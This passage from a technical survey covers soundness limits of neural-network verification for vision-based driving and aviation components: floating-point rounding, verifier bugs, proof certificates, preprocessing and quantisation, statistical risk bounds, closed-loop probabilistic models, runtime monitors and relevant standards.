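*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that correct bounds on the exact output need not contain the deployed output. The sum above is an example. An interval-based verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, every step is exact and the interval contains only the exact sum, 1. But a program that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0. If the verifier uses the program's order, it bounds 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final interval from 0 to 2 contains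 both results.

For a proof to hold for the deployed program, the verifier needs the order of additions in every sum, the precision and the rounding rule. If the program always adds in the same order, interval bounds computed in that order are sound for it. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem the researchers suspect is NP-hard. They also built networks that exploit these differences, and every verifier they tested wrongly certified some of them. *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool, FPRev, that can recover the order of addition used by a given combination of software and hardware.

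A looser bound avoids the need to know the order. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, a sum of n products, added in any order with rounding to the nearest number, has an error of at most

n u (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

provided that no value becomes too large or too small for the format. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the error is at most 0.003. In half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the bound is 24, which is too loose for most purposes.

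Errors from one layer also pass through all later ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, derives a bound for the whole network. With exact numbers, a network is robust if its margin at the reference image exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the radius. Murray's check has the form

margin > Lε + D

where D limits the effect of rounding everywhere in the ball. It takes milliseconds per image, but so far the certifier handles only fully connected networks.

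### How much rounding matters in practice

Jia and Rinard (2020) conducted the first systematic search for such failures, reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They dimmed test images until an exact verifier could only just prove them robust, then looked for nearby images that the running program classified differently. They refuted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases, using 64 images and five implementations of the convolution layers. Winograd convolution, which is faster but less precise, accounted for 32 of the 82.

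Ordinary images usually have more margin. Murray tested three image classifiers at their usual Euclidean radii of 0.141 to 0.3 and found no false certificate for any test image, even from a certifier that ignores rounding in the network. Murray did find false certificates for images very close to a decision boundary, at radii of up to 0.000002 in single precision and 0.009 in half precision. A radius of 0.009 is about two grey levels in a single colour value, so a team that deploys in half precision should take rounding seriously.

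A certifier that ignores rounding cannot detect when the errors are large. Murray found false certificates for 0.25% to 7.9% of the certified images on deliberately manipulated versions of the same classifiers, which lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Teams therefore need a bound such as D if they receive a network from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999, because the difference is not guaranteed to cover the rounding errors.

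Fixed-point arithmetic removes part of the problem because it stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, and sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they overflow. Jia and Rinard propose a similar scheme for ordinary hardware, with activations that are multiples of s₀ and weights that are multiples of s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁, so rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum if the error is below half of s₀s₁. With both steps at 1/256, the error has to stay below 0.0000076. The coarser numbers change the network, however, so the team has to verify the changed version.

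Verifying the program code directly would cover all these details, but current tools cannot do it for realistic networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

### Bugs in verifiers

A programming error can also make a verifier wrong about the exact network, and benchmarks with known answers can reveal this. The designer of SAT ReLU knew which of the underlying puzzles have a solution, and therefore knew that 50 of its instances have a counterexample and 50 do not. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. The verifiers α,β-CROWN,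 NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs for some of these instances.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use a library called auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that an average-pooling layer moves its window by exactly the window's width, and computed wrong bounds without a warning when this was not so. On one network, both tools "proved" all nine instances with planted counterexamples. The developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, so PyRAT would be a better choice for checking a proof by α,β-CROWN.

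Competition penalties are harder to interpret, because they also cover missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties in 2026, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. In Ladner and colleagues' results, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from a single text-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on SoundnessBench, and PyRAT received none. A team should check a tool's record on the kinds of layers in the team's network, and run the tool on a few small networks of the same type with known counterexamples.

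### Which counterexamples count

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples, when replayed, broke the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance in the check for violations and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The tolerance raised the number of answers counted as incorrect from 62 to 495.

A tolerance can lead to a penalty for a correct proof because it changes the property. Suppose a network computes the estimate 60x from a brightness x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.5, and the estimate must not exceed 30 metres. The property is true, since the largest estimate is exactly 30 metres. If the organisers accept inputs that miss the precondition by up to 0.000001, then x = 0.500001 gives 30.00006 metres and counts as a counterexample, so a verifier that proved the original property receives a penalty.

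The 2026 rule therefore allows a tolerance only on the output, and a counterexample that is valid only with that tolerance does not refute another tool's proof. The organisers compute the output by running the submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on a CPU rather than a GPU.

The fixed software makes the verdict reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still get a different verdict on another computer. A team verifying a perception component should therefore replay each counterexample on the vehicle's computer. A counterexample that violates the specification only on the verifier's computer is a sign that the margin is too small.

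### Proofs that another program can check

An answer of "proved" cannot be checked by such a replay. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that verifying the verifier itself is rarely practical because these tools are large and optimised for speed. Some verifiers instead produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree of the verifier's case splits with a list of multipliers for each final case. The multipliers rely on the Farkas lemma, which states that linear inequalities have no common solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction. In the earlier example y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, a counterexample with both ReLUs active would need 2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0, while the input range requires x₁ ≤ 1. Adding the first inequality to twice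 the second gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2, so the certificate for this case is the multipliers 1 and 2. The checker repeats the addition and confirms that the tree includes both signs at every split.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so the checker does not round. It also proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The number of cases is a bigger obstacle because it can grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

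Few verifiers produce certificates. Marabou does, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first formally verified checker for such proofs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with another solver and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. The competition does not require certificates yet, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

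A valid certificate rules out a wrong proof, but the proof usually concerns the network as computed in exact arithmetic. *TorchLean* (2026), which checks certificates in the proof assistant Lean, separates its formal model of floating-point arithmetic from the hardware's actual arithmetic, which the user has to trust.

### Changes before and after the network

A robustness proof covers a ball around the array that enters the network, but the disturbance may occur in the larger camera image, before the software resizes it. If the software shrinks the image by averaging, a change of at most one grey level per camera value stays within one grey level. Bicubic resizing can amplify the change because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between pixels, one common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, or 1.5625 in two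 dimensions, so the proof needs a radius of at least 1.5625/255 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

Different libraries may also resize the same frame differently. A team can run recorded frames through both the software used for the proof and the deployed software, and measure the largest difference d between the two resulting arrays for each frame. If the proof covers a maximum-change radius ε, it still covers a radius of ε − d around the deployed array. For example, if ε = 2/255 and d = 1/255, the remaining radius is 1/255.

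**Compression.** JPEG rounds the average brightness of each 8-by-8 pixel block to a fixed step, which is two grey levels at a common medium quality. Changing one pixel by one grey level can push the average to the next step and shift all 64 pixels by two levels. A proof for a radius of 1/255, or one grey level, at the network's input does not cover this shift. The team can compress slightly altered copies of recorded frames to measure how far the decoded values move, but this test does not establish an upper limit. Sending uncompressed images to the network avoids the problem.

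Quantising a network, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, produces a different network. If the limit is 15 metres, a verifier might prove that the original network's estimate stays below 14.2 metres throughout a ball of inputs. If a second query proves that the quantised network's estimate is never more than 0.5 metres higher in that ball, the quantised estimate stays below 14.7 metres and still meets the limit. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison. Measuring the difference on test images is not enough, because the difference may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

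**Model conversion.** Converting a network for a particular chip may merge layers or replace operations. The team should verify the converted file where possible, and compare every layer's output before and after conversion on recorded frames. *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation, using theoretical rounding limits and measured errors. A difference above the tolerance suggests a fault, such as different padding at the image border. ONNX files lack implementation details such as the order of addition, so a proof about the converted file still needs a rounding bound.

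**Box selection.** A proof of the YOLO benchmark's property guarantees a suitable box in the network's raw output. The software then usually keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. Suppose the correct box around a car has a score of 0.6, and a box around that car and its neighbour has a score of 0.7. If their overlap (IoU) is 0.55 and the deletion threshold is 0.5, the software deletes the correct box even though the proof is valid. To rule this out, the team can add a condition to the query: any box that could cause the correct one to be deleted must also meet the requirement. The team should also run the deployed selection code on stored raw outputs.

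### When to repeat the proof

Whether a proof survives an update depends on which part of the calculation changed:

| Change | Is a new proof necessary? |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Yes, for every property, unless a verifier bounds the change in the output below the proved margin. |
| Quantisation, or removal of small weights | Yes, with the same exception. |
| Conversion with the same weights and mathematically equivalent layers | No, if the proved margin exceeds the rounding bound for the new program. |
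| New processor, library or number of images per run | No, under the same condition. |
| New resizing or compression | Not for the network, but the team has to work out again which camera images the proof covers. |
| New thresholds for box selection | Only for properties of the final boxes. |

The exception is rarely useful for retrained networks, because even a short training run can change the output considerably somewhere in the ball. Repeating the original query is usually simpler.

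To detect such changes, a team can store a checksum of the verified model file with each proof, along with the versions of the pre-processing, the runtime library and the box selection. The vehicle's software can then compare these with its own at start-up and identify a model installed without a matching proof.

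## Combining the results into one evaluation

A checksum can confirm that a proof applies to the installed network, but to show that the car will stop in time, a team also has to connect the proof to the contract and to measurements on real images. It also needs a way to detect during operation when an assumption no longer holds.

### The order of work

The contract comes first because every later result refers to it. Quick checks then come before slow ones, since a counterexample found in minutes saves hours spent on proofs about a network the team will retrain anyway. Deployment checks come after the proofs because they use the margins from them, and the closed-loop analysis should use the version of the network the team intends to install.

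| Stage | Fix beforehand | Pass | Back to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract | Speed, road surface, frame rate, controller | Every permitted estimate keeps the system safe | No achievable accuracy is enough: change the controller or the operating conditions |
| 2. Specification checks | Example outputs with known verdicts | The specification sorts them all correctly, and real images meet its precondition | It accepts a wrong output or covers no images: rewrite it |
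| 3. Search for counterexamples | Perturbation set, time limit | The search finds nothing | Valid counterexample: retrain |
| 4. Generated tests | Mix of scenes, number of tests | The upper limit on the failure rate meets the target | Valid failures: retrain. Invalid images: repair the generator |
| 5. Proofs or certificates | Images, radius, time limit | The planned share of images has a proof | Counterexample: retrain. Too many unsolved: make the network easier to verify or claim less |
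| 6. Deployment checks | Largest permitted difference | The installed software stays within the proved margin | Larger difference: verify the installed version |
| 7. Closed-loop analysis | Fresh recordings, confidence levels | The limit on unsafe or uncovered cases meets the target | Retrain, or narrow the operating conditions |
| 8. Run-time monitoring | Alarm thresholds, fallback action | The monitor misses few dangerous cases and raises few false alarms | Adjust the thresholds on separate data |

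After a change, the team returns to the earliest stage whose result the change affects. For example, it returns to stage 3 after retraining the network and to stage 1 after replacing the controller. Results from one stage can also guide work in another. Zheng and colleagues recommend using formal analysis to direct tests towards the boundaries of a contract, and using test failures to correct the contract's assumptions.

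Test data lose their value once they have influenced the design, so a team needs separate recordings for training and repairs, for setting monitor thresholds, and for the final measurement. The team should split the recordings by drive, not by frame.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely, even when each attempt uses fresh data. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If a team tests ten such versions, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The team can account for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With five attempts, each is allowed a 1% error probability and so requires 4,603 tests without a failure instead of 2,995.

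### The braking example from start to finish

An encounter here is one approach to a stationary vehicle. The critical picture is the last one taken while a collision can still be prevented. The counts and measurements in the table are invented.

| Stage | Claim | Inputs covered | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car stops in time if the critical estimate is at most 6.75 metres too long | All encounters at up to 15 m/s | Braking at 6 m/s² after 0.2 seconds, ten pictures a second | Holds by calculation |
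| 2 | The written requirement has the intended meaning | 40 example outputs | The examples include the usual mistakes | 40 correct verdicts |
| 3 | An attack finds no violation | Altered copies of 500 images that the attack tries | The attack runs correctly | 3 violations, none after retraining |
| 4 | At most 0.1% of simulated encounters break the contract | The simulator's mix of scenes | Independent tests that meet the precondition | No violation in 2,995 |
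| 5 | Changes of up to 1/255 per colour value cannot break the contract | Balls around 500 recorded critical images | Exact arithmetic | 430 proved, 70 unsolved |
| 6 | The installed software returns almost the same estimates | 10,000 recorded frames | Identical frames enter both versions | Largest difference 0.02 metres |
| 7 | At most 0.2% of encounters fall outside the operating conditions | Encounters of a test fleet | Random sample | None in 1,497 |
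| 7 | At most 0.1% of encounters inside them break the contract | Encounters inside the operating conditions | Random sample, true distance from a reference sensor | None in 2,995 |
| 8 | The monitor misses at most 10% of encounters outside the operating conditions | Encounters outside them | Random sample | None missed in 29 |

The contract turns the two measurements in stage 7 into a system claim. It guarantees a safe stop whenever the encounter lies inside the operating conditions and the component keeps to the contract. The share of encounters without this guarantee is therefore

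P(outside) + P(inside, but contract broken) ≤ 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.3%

The sum does not require independence. Each of the two limits is a 95% bound, so each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore at most 10%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. For a joint confidence of 95%, the team could use two 97.5% bounds, which need 1,843 and 3,688 encounters instead of 1,497 and 2,995.

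The 0.3% is an upper limit on the rate of uncovered encounters. It is a poor guide to the crash rate, since a car may stop safely despite a bad estimate. It is also far too high for a product, because a car that approaches ten stationary vehicles a day could have an uncovered encounter about once a month. Lowering only the contract's share to 0.001% would require 299,572 encounters without a violation.

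### Results that do not add up

A smoothing certificate may have a 0.1% error probability, and a component may break its contract in 0.1% of encounters. Their sum, 0.2%, is meaningless because only the second number is a share of encounters. The 430 proofs in the example do not reduce the 0.3% either, because they address the separate danger of slight changes to the image, whether deliberate or accidental.

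A team can turn proofs into a rate by sampling encounters at random and verifying one critical image from each. If the verifier proves the property for 950 of 1,000 such images, then with 95% confidence the property holds for the critical image in at least about 93.7% of all encounters. Because this rate is a share of encounters, the team can add it to other shares of encounters from the same distribution.

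Rates per frame also need to be converted to rates per encounter. If each encounter has 20 frames that matter, violations in 0.1% of frames can affect up to 2% of encounters. A rate measured in a simulator should be included in the sum only if there is a limit on how far the simulated scenes differ from real ones.

### Calculating the risk in the closed loop

For a network such as TaxiNet, which often breaks its contract, a probabilistic model of the closed loop can estimate the remaining danger. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such a model as follows:

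1. Divide the true positions and headings into a few intervals, and do the same for the estimates.
2. Run the network on labelled images and count how often each true interval leads to each estimate. This table of counts is a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each row by its total to get probabilities.
4. Combine them with the controller and the dynamics. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the probabilities of all estimates that make the controller steer from s to s′.
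5. Use the program PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the permitted 8 metres or 35 degrees.

The 11,108 test images gave these probabilities for the heading:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model's size depends on the number of intervals, not the size of the network, so the method also works for networks that no verifier can handle. However, the model's probabilities are estimated from image counts. The network output "right" for none of the 2,101 images with a heading to the left, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. With 95% confidence, the true probability could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues account for such uncertainty with a second tool, FACT, which uses the counts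 to compute a confidence interval for the probability of failure.

The interval does not cover errors in the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the test images are independent samples from the distribution in operation and that this distribution does not change. It also assumes that errors in position and heading are independent of each other and that each estimate depends only on the current state. A shadow that misleads the network in several consecutive images violates the last assumption, and several wrong commands in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread over a long run.

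The study also added a guard that uses rules learned from the activity of the network's units to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 9,125 of the images (82.1%). After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it aborts. If rejections were independent and the limit were three, the system would abort at 0.57% of its steps (0.179³) and in about 16% of 30-step runs. But a second picture of the same glare will probably be rejected too, so the system would abort more often than this. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu reports that guards improved safety in the model and describes the whole approach as an average-case analysis.

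### Separate models for bright and dark

An average over all images can hide a dangerous condition. In bright images of an aircraft left of the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the correct pair of outputs 475 times and "centred, pointing left" 39 times. In dark images, it gave the correct pair 125 times and the same wrong pair 765 times. Watson and colleagues therefore built one confusion matrix and one Markov model for each lighting condition. They define a scenario as 20 time steps in one condition. The table gives the probability of leaving the permitted limits during two scenarios. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the analysis assumes the worst case for the remaining probability.

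| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mixture at every step | 30.7% |

The mixture corresponds to a single model for all images. It overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. With separate models, a team could see that excluding darkness from the operating conditions removes most of the risk.

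To combine scenarios, the method summarises each one by a vector b and a matrix A. The vector contains the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state. The probability of failure in two consecutive scenarios is then

b₁ + A₁b₂

One example in the paper has two safe states. A scenario that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. For a scenario that starts in state 2, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A sequence of two scenarios that starts in state 1 therefore fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

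If nobody knows the order or number of scenarios, a more general rule applies. It needs a condition on the starting probabilities that limits the risk of one scenario to ε and that still holds afterwards for the runs that have not failed. The risk over k scenarios is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For the small example, the condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The paper gives ε = 0.15, which is too low because starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Over two scenarios, the risk of failure from this start is 30.1%. The rule gives a valid upper bound of 31.1% with ε = 0.17, but with ε = 0.15 the bound is 27.8%, which is below the actual risk.

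For TaxiNet in any sequence of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues found ε = 0.306, which limits the risk to 51.8% after two scenarios and 83.9% after five. These limits apply only to starts that meet the condition, so they do not contradict the 55.1% in the table. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which limits the risk to 9.6% over ten scenarios.

They also modelled a small racing car with a laser scanner. Starting under similarly favourable conditions, it failed with a probability of up to 33.8% on four left turns, 6.9% on four right turns and 0% on four straight sections, so it was much better suited to a clockwise track. Watson and colleagues warn that these models are highly simplified, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the absolute figures. The method also covers only the conditions for which a team has data. Dusk, for example, may resemble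 neither the bright nor the dark images.

### Moving to a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the question of whether a result still holds in a different environment. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect estimates in each state and compute a confidence interval for the probability of every estimate. The intervals define a whole family of models, which contains the true one with confidence 1 − α.
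2. Let a model checker find the member of the family with the lowest probability of safe behaviour. This gives a lower limit, 1 − β.
3. Collect new data in the new environment and compute which probabilities they make plausible. The share of these that falls inside the old intervals is the confidence, 1 − γ, that the family still fits.

The intended result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

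In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a point without hitting two barriers, using noisy estimates of the point's position. With 576 states, 200 estimates per state and α = 5%, the lower limit on success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a nearer start. A low limit does not necessarily mean the system is dangerous, because dividing the space into coarse squares makes the analysis include movements that the agent cannot make. In a separate comparison, reducing the sides of the squares from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5 raised the limit from 3.6% to 6.7%, 69.5% and 99.98%.

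For validation, Peper and colleagues used four data sets from the original environment and ten from environments with a constant error added to the estimates. The confidence that the model still fitted was 65% to 78% for the original environment and 0% for all ten others, in which the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. They left out smaller shifts because it was uncertain how these should be classified. A moderate change, such as light rain, would probably be harder to detect.

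In a second test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, using a vision network to estimate its position. The lower limit on success was 99.91%, but this was for starting states close to the goal, with the car already moving fast towards it.

For each state, the method computes a confidence figure for how well the new data fit the intervals, and the experiments report the median over all states. But the nested statement requires every state to fit at the same time, and a median of 75% is compatible with a complete mismatch in almost half of them. Even with 99% confidence in each of 576 states, the joint confidence would be only 0.3% if the states were independent. The published procedure also divides α among the estimates within one state but not among the states. With α = 5%, the expected number of states with an interval that misses the true probability could be as high as about 29.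 A team that wants a valid guarantee should divide both error probabilities among all states, which takes much more data.

### Checking contracts during simulation

A simulation that records only crashes misses any dangerous mistake that doesn't cause a crash. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta therefore gave each part of a driving system its own contract. Perception had to place other cars in the correct lane and within 2 metres of their true position along the road. Control had to brake whenever the estimated gap was no more than the braking distance plus 1 metre. A model checker proved that these contracts, together with assumptions about other traffic, rule out a crash.

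The driving agent InterFuser then drove through 144 motorway scenarios in two kinds of weather, 288 runs in total. It crashed in 62 runs. Perception broke its contract in 169 runs, so at least 107 runs contained a perception error but no crash. In the dangerous moments just before the crashes, perception broke its contract in 58 of the 62 cases, control in 52, and both in 51.

The combination of violations indicates what to repair:

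| Outcome | Component contracts | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | At least one broken | A fault without consequences this time, or a contract stricter than necessary | Repair the component, or relax the contract and repeat the proof |
| Crash | At least one broken | The component probably contributed | Repair it |
| Crash | All kept | An error in the contracts, the model or the crash detection | Correct the error before using any results |

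The last row applied to three crashes. Another car had hit the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the simulator counted this as a frontal collision. Goyal and colleagues also found runs that violated their assumptions about traffic, for instance when another car cut in too closely. They had excluded such behaviour, so the proof does not cover these runs. In the braking example, these runs would count towards the 0.2% of encounters outside the operating conditions.

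By their criterion, the agent could have avoided only one of the 62 crashes by braking after the danger began. A likely reason is that InterFuser detects vehicles only up to 20 metres ahead. At the assumed deceleration of 4.6 m/s², a car needs more than 20 metres to stop from any speed above 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). Better distance estimates alone would not make such a car safe on a motorway. A perception contract should therefore also state the distance at which the system must detect a vehicle.

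### Monitors for broken assumptions

Every result so far depends on assumptions that may fail in operation. A monitor can check some of them continuously and hand control to a simpler, verified controller when an assumption fails. The monitor's thresholds usually come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds are empirical and are not a formal guarantee.

Monitoring the operating conditions is the most direct approach, but a car cannot measure all of them. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts from a Scenic program defining the permitted scenes, then learns to predict from the available measurements whether the car is within those conditions or about to leave them.

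In the braking example, a monitor that misses at most 10% of encounters outside the operating conditions lowers the limit on uncovered encounters to

0.2% × 10% + 0.1% = 0.12%

This requires a fallback that is safe in all the encounters the monitor catches. The calculation now uses three 95% bounds, so the joint confidence is at least 85%. For the monitor, 29 encounters outside the operating conditions without a miss are enough for the 10% limit, but a fleet in which 0.2% of encounters fall outside those conditions has to record about 14,500 encounters to collect 29 of them.

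A perception contract cannot serve directly as a monitor, because the true state x is unknown in operation. An inverse or preimage contract reverses the question and gives all true states that could have led to the estimate y:

M⁻¹(y) = all x for which y is in M(x)

In the earlier fog example, the true distance was 23 metres, but the estimate was 8 metres too high, at 31, and the car drove on. With the inverse contract, the controller calculates that the true distance may be as short as 31 − 8 = 23 metres. This is inside the critical interval, so the controller brakes.

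In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested the idea on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. They trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to return an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a target box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in ten out of ten runs, compared with one out of ten when it acted on every estimate. With only ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

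The ellipsoid did not contain the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. That share rose to 11.05% when Sun and colleagues delayed the camera images more than in the training data. An inverse contract is itself a learned component with its own operating conditions, so a software update that changes the camera's timing can invalidate it.

Miao and colleagues used a preimage contract in the simulated car-following system mentioned earlier. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, returns a different possible true state each time it runs on the same estimate. Repeated runs give a set of possible states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one, such as the one with the shortest distance to the car ahead. The 45 unsafe scenarios all involved fog or rain. The correction made 33 of them safe, and in those the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. On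 test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The safety proof requires the set to contain the true state every time, so it doesn't cover the other 8.8% of cases.

Pasareanu proposes switching to a safe state whenever the estimate-only monitor from the taxiing study detects a sequence of estimates that violates the assumption. An inaccurate network would trigger this switch often, so a team has to report the rate of false alarms along with the rate of missed dangers.

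### What the standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions of the learned component, manage the training and test data, and verify the performance, stability and robustness of both the trained model and the installed version. A 2023 study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods as a source of evidence for this verification, chiefly for stability and robustness. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE drafted ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning.

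ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety risks from AI in road vehicles, including those from inadequate outputs. It calls for safety requirements for the AI components, suitable data, verification and validation, and an argument that connects this evidence to the vehicle's safety. A proof or a test result can support part of that argument.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) deals most directly with formal proof. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks, in any industry. Such a proof is evidence only that specified changes to the input keep the output within limits.

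The aviation documents were still changing in 2025, so a team should check the current editions. Before starting the proofs, it should also agree with the certifying authority on which tests the proofs may replace.
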